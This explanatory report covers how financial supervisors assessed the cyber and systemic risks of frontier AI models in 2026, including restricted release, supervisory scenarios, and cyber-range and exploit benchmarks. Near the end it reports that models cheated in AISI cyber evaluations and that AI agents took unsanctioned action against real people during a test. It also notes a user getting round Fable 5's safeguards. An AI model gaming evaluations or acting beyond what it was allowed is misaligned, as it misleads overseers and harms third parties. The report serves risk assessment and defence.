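# How financial supervisors assess the systemic and cyber risks of frontier AI models before wider release

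## What financial supervisors do and why frontier AI models concern them

Financial supervisors are the public bodies, including some central banks, that oversee banks, insurers, securities markets and payment systems. Since April 2026, many supervisors have been assessing particular frontier AI models as well as the firms they oversee. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. They began assessing models in response to Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from the public because of its skill at breaking into software.

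Banks depend on a large amount of software, including ledgers, payment links and phone apps. Some of it is decades old, and outside suppliers control much of it. Anything that makes software easier to attack therefore makes banks more vulnerable. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, describes the problem mainly as one of time. Frontier models shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so firms have less time to repair it. The same models also help defenders find and repair flaws, and the paper leaves open which side will gain more.

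### The three tasks and who does them

A bank needs a licence to take deposits. In exchange, it must follow rules on capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), submit regular reports, admit inspectors, and fix problems when its supervisor orders it to. Insurers, exchanges and brokers face similar requirements. Supervisors use these powers for three tasks, which a hypothetical attack that shuts down a mid-sized bank for three days helps to distinguish.

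When a bank's systems fail, the supervisor responsible for the soundness of individual firms checks whether the bank can restore them and bear the cost. Much of this comes under operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep essential services running through a disruption or to restore them quickly. The authority responsible for financial stability examines the effects on everyone who was waiting for the bank's payments. Financial stability is the financial system's ability to keep providing payments, credit and insurance through shocks, and systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the whole system stops working properly. Supervision of market conduct, which is how firms behave towards customers and in markets, covers whether the bank told its customers the truth, whether it compensated them for their losses, and whether anybody traded on the news before it was public.

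| Task | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness of single firms | Federal Reserve, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation; the states for insurers | Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England | European Central Bank for the largest euro-area banks; national authorities for most other firms |
| Stability of the system | Financial Stability Oversight Council, Federal Reserve | Financial Policy Committee of the Bank of England | European Systemic Risk Board, European Central Bank, national authorities |
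| Market conduct | Securities and Exchange Commission, Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Financial Conduct Authority | National market authorities, with the European Securities and Markets Authority |

The table makes the institutions look more separate than they are. The Federal Reserve appears twice, and in effect so does the Bank of England. The Financial Stability Oversight Council is a committee of American agency heads chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole. It can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot order a bank to act.

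The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities for the G20 group of large economies. It has no power to bind its members and works through shared standards and peer pressure. Specialised committees write the standards for each financial sector, and the best known is the Basel Committee, which covers banks. Under its principles, as Crisanto and colleagues summarise them, a bank should identify its critical operations, map what those operations depend on, and have a documented policy for repairing software. The principles were not written with frontier AI in mind, but when Crisanto and colleagues looked at how authorities in eleven jurisdictions had responded to Mythos Preview, they found few new rules for AI. Most authorities were telling firms to follow the existing rules, but much faster.

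That response fits the danger of hacking better than it fits market misconduct. A bank that lets an AI model trade securities or advise customers may end up with manipulation, collusion or mis-selling even if no computer is hacked or malfunctions.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Four terms recur in every supervisory document on the subject, and one software flaw can illustrate them all. OpenBSD is an operating system known for tight security, and many firewalls (the filters between a private network and the internet) run on it. According to Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let anyone able to connect to a machine running the system crash it remotely.

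The mistake was a vulnerability, a weakness in software or systems that an attacker can use. Until OpenBSD's maintainers learned of it, it was also a zero-day, so called because the software's maker has had zero days to fix it. A program that crashes the machine by opening the connection in a way that triggers the mistake would be an exploit, a working method of using a vulnerability to cause harm. The corrected code that the maintainers have since issued is a patch.

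A patch protects only the computers it is installed on. A bank has to find out which of its computers run the faulty software, check that the patch does not disrupt the payment system, and schedule the restart. Until then, those computers remain open to attack through a flaw that is no longer a zero-day but is now publicly known. Supervisors therefore press banks on how long they take to patch.

Attackers also combine flaws. Mythos Preview found several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and chained them together so that someone with ordinary user access could take complete control of the machine. A bank that ranks its flaws one at a time and leaves the minor ones for next quarter can miss this danger. Crisanto and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, could already find zero-days in complex software.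 They say the jump was in Mythos Preview's much greater success at turning vulnerabilities into working exploits.

### Restricted release and the models of 2026

A model that can find software vulnerabilities for defenders can also find them for attackers, and developers often cannot tell from the wording of a request which of them is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to look for vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may be preparing a patch or an attack. Developers have responded with restricted release, in which they give a model to selected organisations before releasing it to the public, or instead of doing so.

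Restricted release took two forms in 2026. In one, Anthropic withheld an entire model, Mythos Preview, from general release. In April it gave the model to eleven launch partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Google and one bank, JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were all to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. In June the programme expanded to include about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

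The other form withholds only the version with fewer safeguards from general release. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April and two weeks later offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders. OpenAI said the second model was meant to be more permissive on legitimate security work, not much more capable. Anthropic did the same in June with two products that *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presents as one underlying model. Fable 5 went to everyone, with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

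The difference between the two forms matters to supervisors in practice. Criminals who want a fully withheld model have to steal it or wait for a rival to build its equal, but once the public has a guarded version, much depends on its safeguards. The US government learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and, three days after the model's launch, ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) traced the order to the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

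| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme for verified defenders | Security users who prove their identity meet fewer restrictions |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Eleven partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 7 May | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure |
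| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Fable 5: the public, with safeguards. Mythos 5: a few Glasswing members |
| 12 June | US export directive on both models | Nobody, once Anthropic has complied |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews its GPT-5.6 models; the US government approves a partial return of Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6: a small group of partners. Mythos 5: a set of US organisations |
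| 30 June | The US government lifts the directive | Fable 5: the public again, from 1 July |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands its Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals who qualify, in three tiers of access |
| 5 November | OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Cyber | A small number of approved customers |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2: the public, with safeguards. Mythos 5.2: organisations that apply and qualify |

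According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got the models back on 1 July. Some accounts instead give 1 July as the end of the directive.

By autumn, restricted release had changed from an emergency measure into a standing procedure with application forms. Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing into one of the three tiers of its verification programme, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs anyone who wants Mythos for security work to the same programme. OpenAI also became more cautious. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the company rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity on its internal scale, up from "High" for the previous model in the line. OpenAI drew up both the scale and the list of approved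 customers.

The pace of new models also makes supervisors' work difficult. The first GPT-5.6 models came only 50 days after GPT-5.5-Cyber, while a supervisor may take a year to plan, run and write up one large exercise with banks. The findings can easily be two or three models out of date.

Some people doubt that restriction helps. Rob Thomas, a senior vice president at IBM, which was outside Project Glasswing, argued in April that "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment". American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* reports his view alongside that of Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation. Zemlin's organisation was part of the project, but he still warned against leaving the best tools to those "with the cash and the headcount". Thomas's argument is strong for code that many people can inspect and repair, but weaker for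 a tool that finds flaws in other people's code faster than they can repair them. Zemlin's worry applies directly to finance, where a small bank may use the same software as a large one but have a fraction of its security staff.

Restricting a model only delays wider access to capabilities like its own. In February, OpenAI expected many models with strong hacking skills to become widely available soon, including open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it, so its maker cannot withdraw it. An order like the one of 12 June would have cut off very little access to such a model.

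### Model danger, firm exposure and system risk

Arguments about these models often conflate three questions that need different evidence: how dangerous a model is, how exposed a bank is, and whether the financial system would keep functioning.

Suppose a model can write an exploit for a flaw in a common database program. A bank that has installed the patch is safe from that exploit, but an unpatched bank may lose access to its records for a day, which would harm the bank and its customers but hardly anyone else. If a cloud company that hosts several hundred banks runs the same unpatched database, all of those banks may stop operating at once. The harm the same model can do therefore depends on the state of a bank's own systems and on how many others rely on the system that fails. Authorities call a supplier a critical third party when its failure could disrupt many financial firms, and some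 jurisdictions can designate such suppliers for direct oversight.

How dangerous a model is depends on the safeguards around it and on the time, computing power, tools and permissions that a user gives it. Crisanto and colleagues therefore advise financial firms to assess the whole AI system, not just the model.

Early reactions to Mythos Preview show how easily questions about a model's abilities get mixed up with questions about the risk to banks and the wider system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in April that the model had completed a 32-step attack on a cyber range, in this case a simulated company network. AISI warned that its ranges lacked the active defenders and defensive tools that real networks often have. The result is good evidence about the model but only weak evidence about any particular bank. In the same week,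 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open", a much broader claim that no test on a simulated network could settle.

The June dispute had the same gap. The government was worried that somebody had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that several weaker, publicly available models found the same ones. If Anthropic is right, that is reassuring about Fable 5 but not for a bank that still has those vulnerabilities, because the means of finding them were already widely available. The directive also showed that a foreign government's decision can take away an AI service many firms rely on, which is a risk to the financial system that involves no hacking. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers in Australia, calls this sovereign access risk.

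Financial supervisors do not approve AI models, and their ordinary powers reach the firms that use a model or suffer an attack, not the company that builds it. They therefore have to judge the risk from indirect evidence. Theory helps them trace how an attack on one firm could spread to others. Controlled tests measure what a model can do, and data on vulnerabilities and incidents show what attackers already do. Developers brief officials and sometimes give them early access to models. Supervisors assess firms' exposure by sending questionnaires and letters, carrying out inspections, and having specialists try to break into a bank's live systems with its consent. Stress tests and crisis exercises come closest to showing whether the financial system would hold up, and market experiments test how AI models behave as traders or advisers.

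## How a cyber attack could become a financial crisis

Most cyber attacks on banks have stayed local. One firm might lose its payment app or customer records for a while, but the rest of the financial system keeps working. According to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the system has depended on attacks rarely succeeding, rarely overlapping, and being expensive to coordinate. Frontier models could weaken all of these conditions at once.

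No cyber attack has yet caused a financial crisis, so supervisors reason through the steps by which one could. Attackers find more flaws, firms have less time to repair them, and a flaw at a shared supplier hits many firms at once. This stops payments or the settlement of trades, and people lose confidence and move their money. The sequence can stop at any of these steps before it becomes a crisis.

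### More flaws and less time to fix them

Specialists used to have to work hard to find a serious flaw in widely used software, so such discoveries were fairly rare. Banks built their routines around that pace, assessing flaws one at a time and repairing the worst first. This works poorly when critical flaws arrive faster than staff can assess them, because the bank then has to choose which attacks to remain vulnerable to.

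Banks have also relied on delays that slow attackers, which the ESRB calls defensive time buffers. Security researchers who find a flaw customarily tell the software's maker in private and wait, often 90 days, before publishing it. Attackers then need time to turn a known flaw into an exploit and fit it to a particular target. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) estimates that this work takes human experts days or weeks, and a frontier model minutes or hours. Patches can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, so firms have to install a patch before attackers can exploit what it reveals.

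A small calculation with invented figures shows what the lost delay does. Start both clocks when the patch comes out. Then:

exposure time = patching time − time to a working exploit

A bank is exposed if attackers can produce an exploit before it installs the patch. Suppose a bank needs 14 days to test and install a patch. If attackers need 21 days to produce an exploit, the bank finishes a week before them and is not exposed. If they need half a day, the bank is exposed for 13.5 days, even though it works as fast as before.

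Cutting the patching time to seven days doesn't reduce the bank's exposure to the slow attackers, but it reduces its exposure to the fast ones to 6.5 days. If attackers already had an exploit a week before the patch existed, as can happen with a zero-day, the time to an exploit is minus seven days and the exposure without the faster patching is 21 days. None of these figures measures damage, because an attacker still has to pick this bank, reach the faulty machine and get past the other defences.

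UK regulators gave the same account of the shrinking gap in November, in non-binding practices that Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes. But patching faster carries its own risk, because a rushed repair could itself start a crisis. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed Windows computers around the world without any attack taking place. The ESRB cites estimates that the incident cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) includes more frequent patching, and the errors that come with it, in every scenario it considers, even the best one.

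### Many firms hit through one supplier

The harm described so far falls on individual banks. The ESRB distinguishes systematic risk, where attackers hit many institutions independently, from systemic risk, where the attacks together impair the financial system. Systematic risk can become systemic mainly through shared software and cloud suppliers.

Suppose ten banks each have a 2% chance of serious disruption in a given year. (These figures are also invented.) If the disruptions are independent, the probability that no bank is disrupted is 81.7%, that exactly one is disrupted is 16.7%, and that exactly two are is 1.5%. The probability of three or more is about 0.09%.

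If half of each bank's risk comes instead from one supplier that all ten use, the chance of at least three banks failing together is about 1%. The supplier fails 1% of the time and causes all ten banks to fail. The banks' separate troubles, at roughly 1% each, add almost nothing to the chance of a joint failure.

| Assumption | At least one bank disrupted | Three or more disrupted | All ten disrupted |
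|---|---|---|---|
| 2% risk each, independent | 18% | 0.09% | practically never |
| 4% risk each, independent | 34% | 0.6% | practically never |
| 2% risk each, half of it from one shared supplier | 10.5% | 1% | 1% |

The middle row shows that doubling every bank's risk, while keeping the banks independent, raises the chance of a multiple failure less than sharing one supplier does. The first column may be more worrying for a supervisor. Years in which any bank has trouble become rarer with the shared supplier, so a supervisor who judged the system by its record of incidents would think it had become safer.

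The example is crude, because a supplier's failure seldom stops every customer and banks have some fallbacks. Authorities know least about its most important input, the shared half. EU law requires many financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these registers may miss the suppliers' own suppliers and underlying open-source components, and that some firms don't have to keep one.

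At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, who also chairs the FSB, focused his advice to the G20 on simultaneous failures. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that he asked financial firms and technology companies to prepare for disruption that hits several firms, or the technology they share, at the same time.

### Payments, cash and confidence

A cyber attack that disables computers at ten banks causes serious disruption but not yet a financial crisis. The danger grows if the attack reaches the systems that financial firms use to pay one another and complete their trades, which supervisors call financial market infrastructures. These systems handle clearing, which establishes who owes what after a trade, and settlement, which is the final handover of the money and securities. The ESRB considers them particularly vulnerable because firms have few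 substitutes for them.

Outages that were not caused by attacks give some idea of the effect an attack could have. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), cites the February 2025 outage of the euro area's TARGET services and the 2023 technical failure of the system behind CHAPS, which carries large sterling payments. Both disrupted core markets, which supports the theory, but neither led to a crisis, so a stoppage alone is evidently not enough to cause one.

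A stoppage causes financial trouble when it leaves a bank short of cash at the moment a payment is due. A healthy bank might expect £100 million in the morning and have promised to pay out £90 million in the afternoon. If the morning payment does not arrive, the bank has to borrow, use its reserves or pay late. If it pays late, its creditors face the same choice. Other banks may then hold back payments they could make, in case they need the cash themselves.

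Customers cannot tell a bank that has gone offline for a day from one that has permanently lost its records. The Bank of England thinks a severe incident could weaken confidence in the wider system, especially if nobody can judge its scale while it is happening. The ESRB adds that even short outages, if they recur or coincide, may persuade people that the system is fragile and lead them to move their money to another institution or country.

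Cyber attacks can also harm banks more gradually. An attack on a telecoms company or a supply chain can leave ordinary businesses without income, and some of them will then miss loan payments. Banks that have to spend more on cyber defence every year also earn less, which leaves them weaker when another shock comes.

### The ESRB's asymmetries, scenarios and warning

The ESRB's July report examines who is least able to withstand such attacks and describes three imbalances. The first is between jurisdictions. The United States and China have nearly all the leading developers, and the ESRB names the French company Mistral as the only prominent one with headquarters in the EU. The second is between attackers and defenders, because frontier models reduce the cost of a sophisticated attack more than the cost of stopping one. The third is between rich and poor institutions. Defence costs are partly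 fixed, so a small bank pays nearly as much as a large one for specialist staff and tools. The ESRB regards this third imbalance as a product of the other two, and concludes in its warning that the weakest link may affect the stability of the whole system.

An appendix contains three hypothetical scenarios, in order of severity.

In the mildest scenario, criminal groups use frontier models to steal from smaller banks, crypto firms and other non-bank financial companies. Several crypto firms lose or leak huge amounts of data, and some go bankrupt. Banks mostly suffer minor losses, though the authorities have to wind up or restructure one of them. No single attack threatens the financial system, and payments continue throughout. But customers lose confidence in small banks and start moving their deposits to large ones. Rating agencies later downgrade the small banks, which pushes more money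 out.

In the next scenario, a few powerful states keep the best models to themselves and use them to spy. Within three months, their agencies have a hidden presence in most large EU banks and financial authorities. The banks notice oddities but attribute them to system noise. This hardly resembles a crisis because everything continues to work, but foreign competitors learn the banks' plans and gradually take their business.

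The third scenario follows the full sequence from cyber attack to financial damage. A hostile state obtains a frontier model, and Western intelligence wrongly expects it to attack military and energy targets. Instead, the state breaks into payment, clearing and settlement systems and prepares a disinformation campaign. When it fears that the model is about to leak, it attacks early, launches the disinformation campaign, and gives the model to criminals and activists so that they join the attack. Backup arrangements cannot cope with the attack, and the ESRB describes the outcome as severe short-term and long-term damage to the EU's financial sector.

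All three scenarios assume that Europe's financial institutions lack proper access to models as good as the attackers'. This seemed realistic when the ESRB wrote the report, which mentions the American export order of June. Washington lifted that order a week before the ESRB published its warning. Another such order is possible, but scenarios in which defenders never have these models cannot show how much wider access would help. Wider access is one of the things the ESRB asks for in its warning.

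The ESRB's General Board adopted its warning on frontier AI models on 25 June and published it on 7 July. According to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. In the warning, the board describes frontier models with hacking ability as a source of systemic risk that currently has no fully effective remedy. It asks authorities to include this risk in their supervision, give priority to protecting payment and settlement systems, and ensure that access to new models does not favour a few institutions or countries. The board committed to reassessing the matter every quarter.

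### The IMF and the Bank of England compared

Adrian and colleagues agree with most of the ESRB's chain but emphasize its middle steps. They are mainly concerned about scale, because AI lets attackers use familiar methods faster and against many more targets, often at the same time, so a weakness in common software exposes everyone who uses it. They also give an economic reason for governments to step in. A bank deciding how much to spend on security may consider its own losses but not those of everyone who depends on it, so it is likely to spend too little.

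Because some attacks will succeed, the note recommends technical barriers that keep an intruder from moving through a network, and well-rehearsed recovery plans. These measures work even if attackers exploit a flaw before firms patch it. The note gives its authors' views, not necessarily those of the IMF.

In July the Bank of England judged that frontier AI had significantly increased risks to financial stability. Like the ESRB, it used three scenarios. The ESRB's begin with an attacker and a motive, whereas the Bank's depend on how fast the models improve, how soon malicious users get them and how quickly firms adapt. The outcomes of the Bank's scenarios depend largely on the size of the backlog of known but unfixed weaknesses.

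| Bank of England scenario | Backlog of unfixed weaknesses | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders stay ahead | Broadly stable | Constant strain from patching, and reliance on a few AI companies |
| Large firms adapt, others lag | Not the main problem | Failure or precautionary shutdown of a shared supplier, software component or utility |
| Attackers pull ahead | Rises sharply | Several firms and suppliers fail together, disrupting payments, trading, clearing and settlement |

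This construction is practical because supervisors can, at least in principle, count unfixed weaknesses and see which scenario they are heading towards, whereas a hostile state's intentions may become clear only when it attacks. The middle scenario also gives supervisors a reason to look beyond the big banks. In it the big banks have done well, and the trouble comes through a small software supplier or a telecoms network that financial supervisors may barely know.

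The Bank's November report extended the concern to cases with no attacker. It warned that AI agents could amplify market swings and pressure on liquidity if many of them respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The share prices and growing debts of AI companies are a separate stability risk, and Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports a warning that AI financing, energy and government-debt troubles could hit at once. The Bank has also moved from describing cyber scenarios to planning for them, and will include frontier AI in its 2027 operational stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

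None of these documents gives a probability for a crisis. The ESRB says that its scenarios imply no likelihood and are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. A rating such as "severe" compares the risk with last quarter's but does not estimate how often the event should happen. Surveys measure how many people are worried, not how likely a crisis is. In a survey the Bank ran in the first half of 2026, before the latest models were announced, 82% of respondents named cyber attack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system.

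The difficulty is partly a lack of data. Insurers can price house fires because there are many fires, but there is no history of cyber attacks bringing down a financial system from which to estimate a rate, and the models keep changing. Supervisors could estimate the probability of each step in the chain and multiply them, but the result would be very sensitive to their assumptions. In the ten-bank example, it rose more than tenfold when the risk came partly from a shared source, even though each bank's own risk stayed the same. Scenarios are better suited to finding out what would break and whether anyone has a plan for it, but supervisors cannot use them to determine whether a given safeguard is worth its cost.

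### Whether attackers gain first

The ESRB expects frontier AI to benefit attackers first and defenders later. Its July report describes the attackers' advantage in the short to medium term as "decisive", while its warning says only that their gains are likely to outweigh the benefits to defenders. The Bank of England leaves the outcome open. In July it thought defenders might, for now, find frontier AI easier to use than attackers do.

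The argument that attackers have the advantage is persuasive because their task is simpler. They need one overlooked weakness, whereas a bank has to keep its services running, test each change, wait for its suppliers and look after old systems whose designers gave little thought to security. But these burdens won't go away with time alone, which is a problem for the ESRB's view that defence will win in the long run. The ESRB bases that view mainly on a comparison with earlier technological shifts, which it does not work out in detail.

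Early evidence is mixed on whether attackers or defenders benefit first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported fixing 423 bugs in a single month, about twenty times its normal rate, while many attackers still lacked the best models. But Mozilla controls its own code, while many organisations rely on software that others maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the maintainers. Some of the rest will be false alarms, but checking and reporting had still fallen far behind discovery. Repairs take longer still, and banks that use the software have to wait for them.

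The defenders' head start depends on how soon comparable models become available to everyone. The Bank cites evidence from AISI that open-weight models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months. If that estimate holds for hacking skills, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, between August and December 2026. Cheap models with weak safeguards could become dangerous before they fully catch up.

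By November the European Central Bank was leaning towards the view that AI helps attackers more than defenders. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) summarises its reasons as cheaper attacks, costlier protection and uneven access to advanced models. Uneven access suggests that the balance may differ between banks. A large bank that can search its own code with a restricted model may already be safer than it was in March, while a small bank that waits for its suppliers' patches could be less safe for years. The two are likely to pay each other through the same system.

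## Controlled tests of what the models can do

Whether frontier AI favours attackers or defenders depends partly on how well the models can hack. Financial supervisors get most of their evidence on this from AISI, which has a model attack a purpose-built target and records how far it gets without human help. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every attempt they completed. The spring results for Claude Mythos Preview now look modest by comparison, but they were recent when the ESRB and the Bank of England published their summer assessments.

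AISI generally runs these tests on closed models with the developer's safeguards switched off, to measure the most a model can do. The scores therefore show what a thief or an approved customer could get out of the model, not what users can get from the public version, which has safeguards.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The tester hides a short secret text, the flag, in a computer system that has a weakness. The model has to find the weakness and use it to retrieve the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the text or doesn't.

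AISI sorts its tasks into four levels by the experience a human would need. Of the 70 tasks it uses to compare models over time, 18 suit a technically minded person with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and eight an expert with more than ten years.

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had a 73% success rate on expert tasks. AISI then tested GPT-5.5, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists expert-task pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

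The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is too small to rank them. All four percentages are consistent with 21 tasks tried five times each, which would put GPT-5.5 ahead by three runs out of 105. The gap of roughly 16 points between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 is harder to attribute to chance.

According to The Decoder, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5, released in July, as a general-purpose model with no specific training for cyber tasks, but still tested it on five cyber benchmarks. Supervisors who watch only for products sold as hacking tools would miss general-purpose models like this one.

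### Two simulated networks

Even an expert-level task tests one skill in isolation. Someone attacking a bank has to move through many machines, from an initial foothold to its critical systems, and keep track of what they learn along the way. AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether models can do this.

"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" has seven steps and involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Banks have little of this technology themselves but depend on power companies that have a great deal of it. In both simulations the model starts with access to the network, so AISI does not test whether it could break in from outside.

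In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not finish Cooling Tower, where it got stuck on the office computers before reaching the industrial part.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

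Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. If the model has the same chance of success on every attempt, six successes in ten are compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with any true rate from about 26% to 88%. At a true rate of 26%, six or more successes would occur in only about one in 40 such experiments, and at 88%, six or fewer would be just as rare. For three successes in ten, the range is 7% to 65%.

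The rise from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more by chance about 18% of the time. The average number of steps is more informative because it also includes the runs in which the model failed.

A low success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. Failed attempts have almost no consequences on these two ranges because nobody is there to notice them, whereas in a bank the first failure might set off an alarm.

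### The harder network of autumn 2026

Since April, AISI has built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. The Last Ones also includes a deliberate attack path, which guarantees that a solution exists. AISI left this out of Zero Energy, so a model has to find a way in that nobody planned.

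AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run.

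| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete successes | Compatible true rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
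| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

A dozen runs are enough here to show that the success was not due to chance. The change was also quick. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models in late June, and AISI had published a separate test of GPT-6 Astra by 28 September.

The attacks were also cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also gives two reasons for caution: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. If the error helped all three models equally, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the head start was not enough on its own for a model to succeed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026)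 reports that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### How a range differs from a bank

Most of the differences make a large bank harder to attack than a range. A bank has thousands of machines, while The Last Ones has about 20. A bank also has active defenders, which AISI's early ranges lacked, and models faced no penalty in those ranges for actions that would trigger a security alert. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Zero Energy extends that finding to a better protected network, but one that still has no active defenders.

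None of these ranges simulates a bank's ledger or its links to payment systems. A model's success in taking over a simulated office network therefore does not show that it could stop payments or corrupt account records, the harms that matter most for financial stability. Finding out whether it could requires tests on banks' own systems.

Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. AISI limits each run on a range to 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and a hostile state could afford to run it for longer. AISI later found that raising such limits changes both how capable a model appears and how fast frontier models seem to be improving.

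Scores can also be too high because models cheat. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so capturing a flag does not always prove that a model has the skill the task was meant to measure. The tests themselves can be dangerous. During one routine AISI evaluation, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and in July a test at OpenAI led to a separate incident.

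### Turning known flaws into exploits

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models turn known flaws into working exploits. It used 898 real vulnerabilities from past versions of widely used software. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, and 193 in the Linux kernel.

For each case, the model gets the target's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model then has two hours to make the target run unauthorized code, and proves it has done so by retrieving a secret. A second AI system checks that the model used the assigned flaw, since exploiting an easier one would be a different task.

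The researchers first ran every case with some standard defences switched off. They then repeated the successful cases with those defences on.

| Model | Solved with defences off | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

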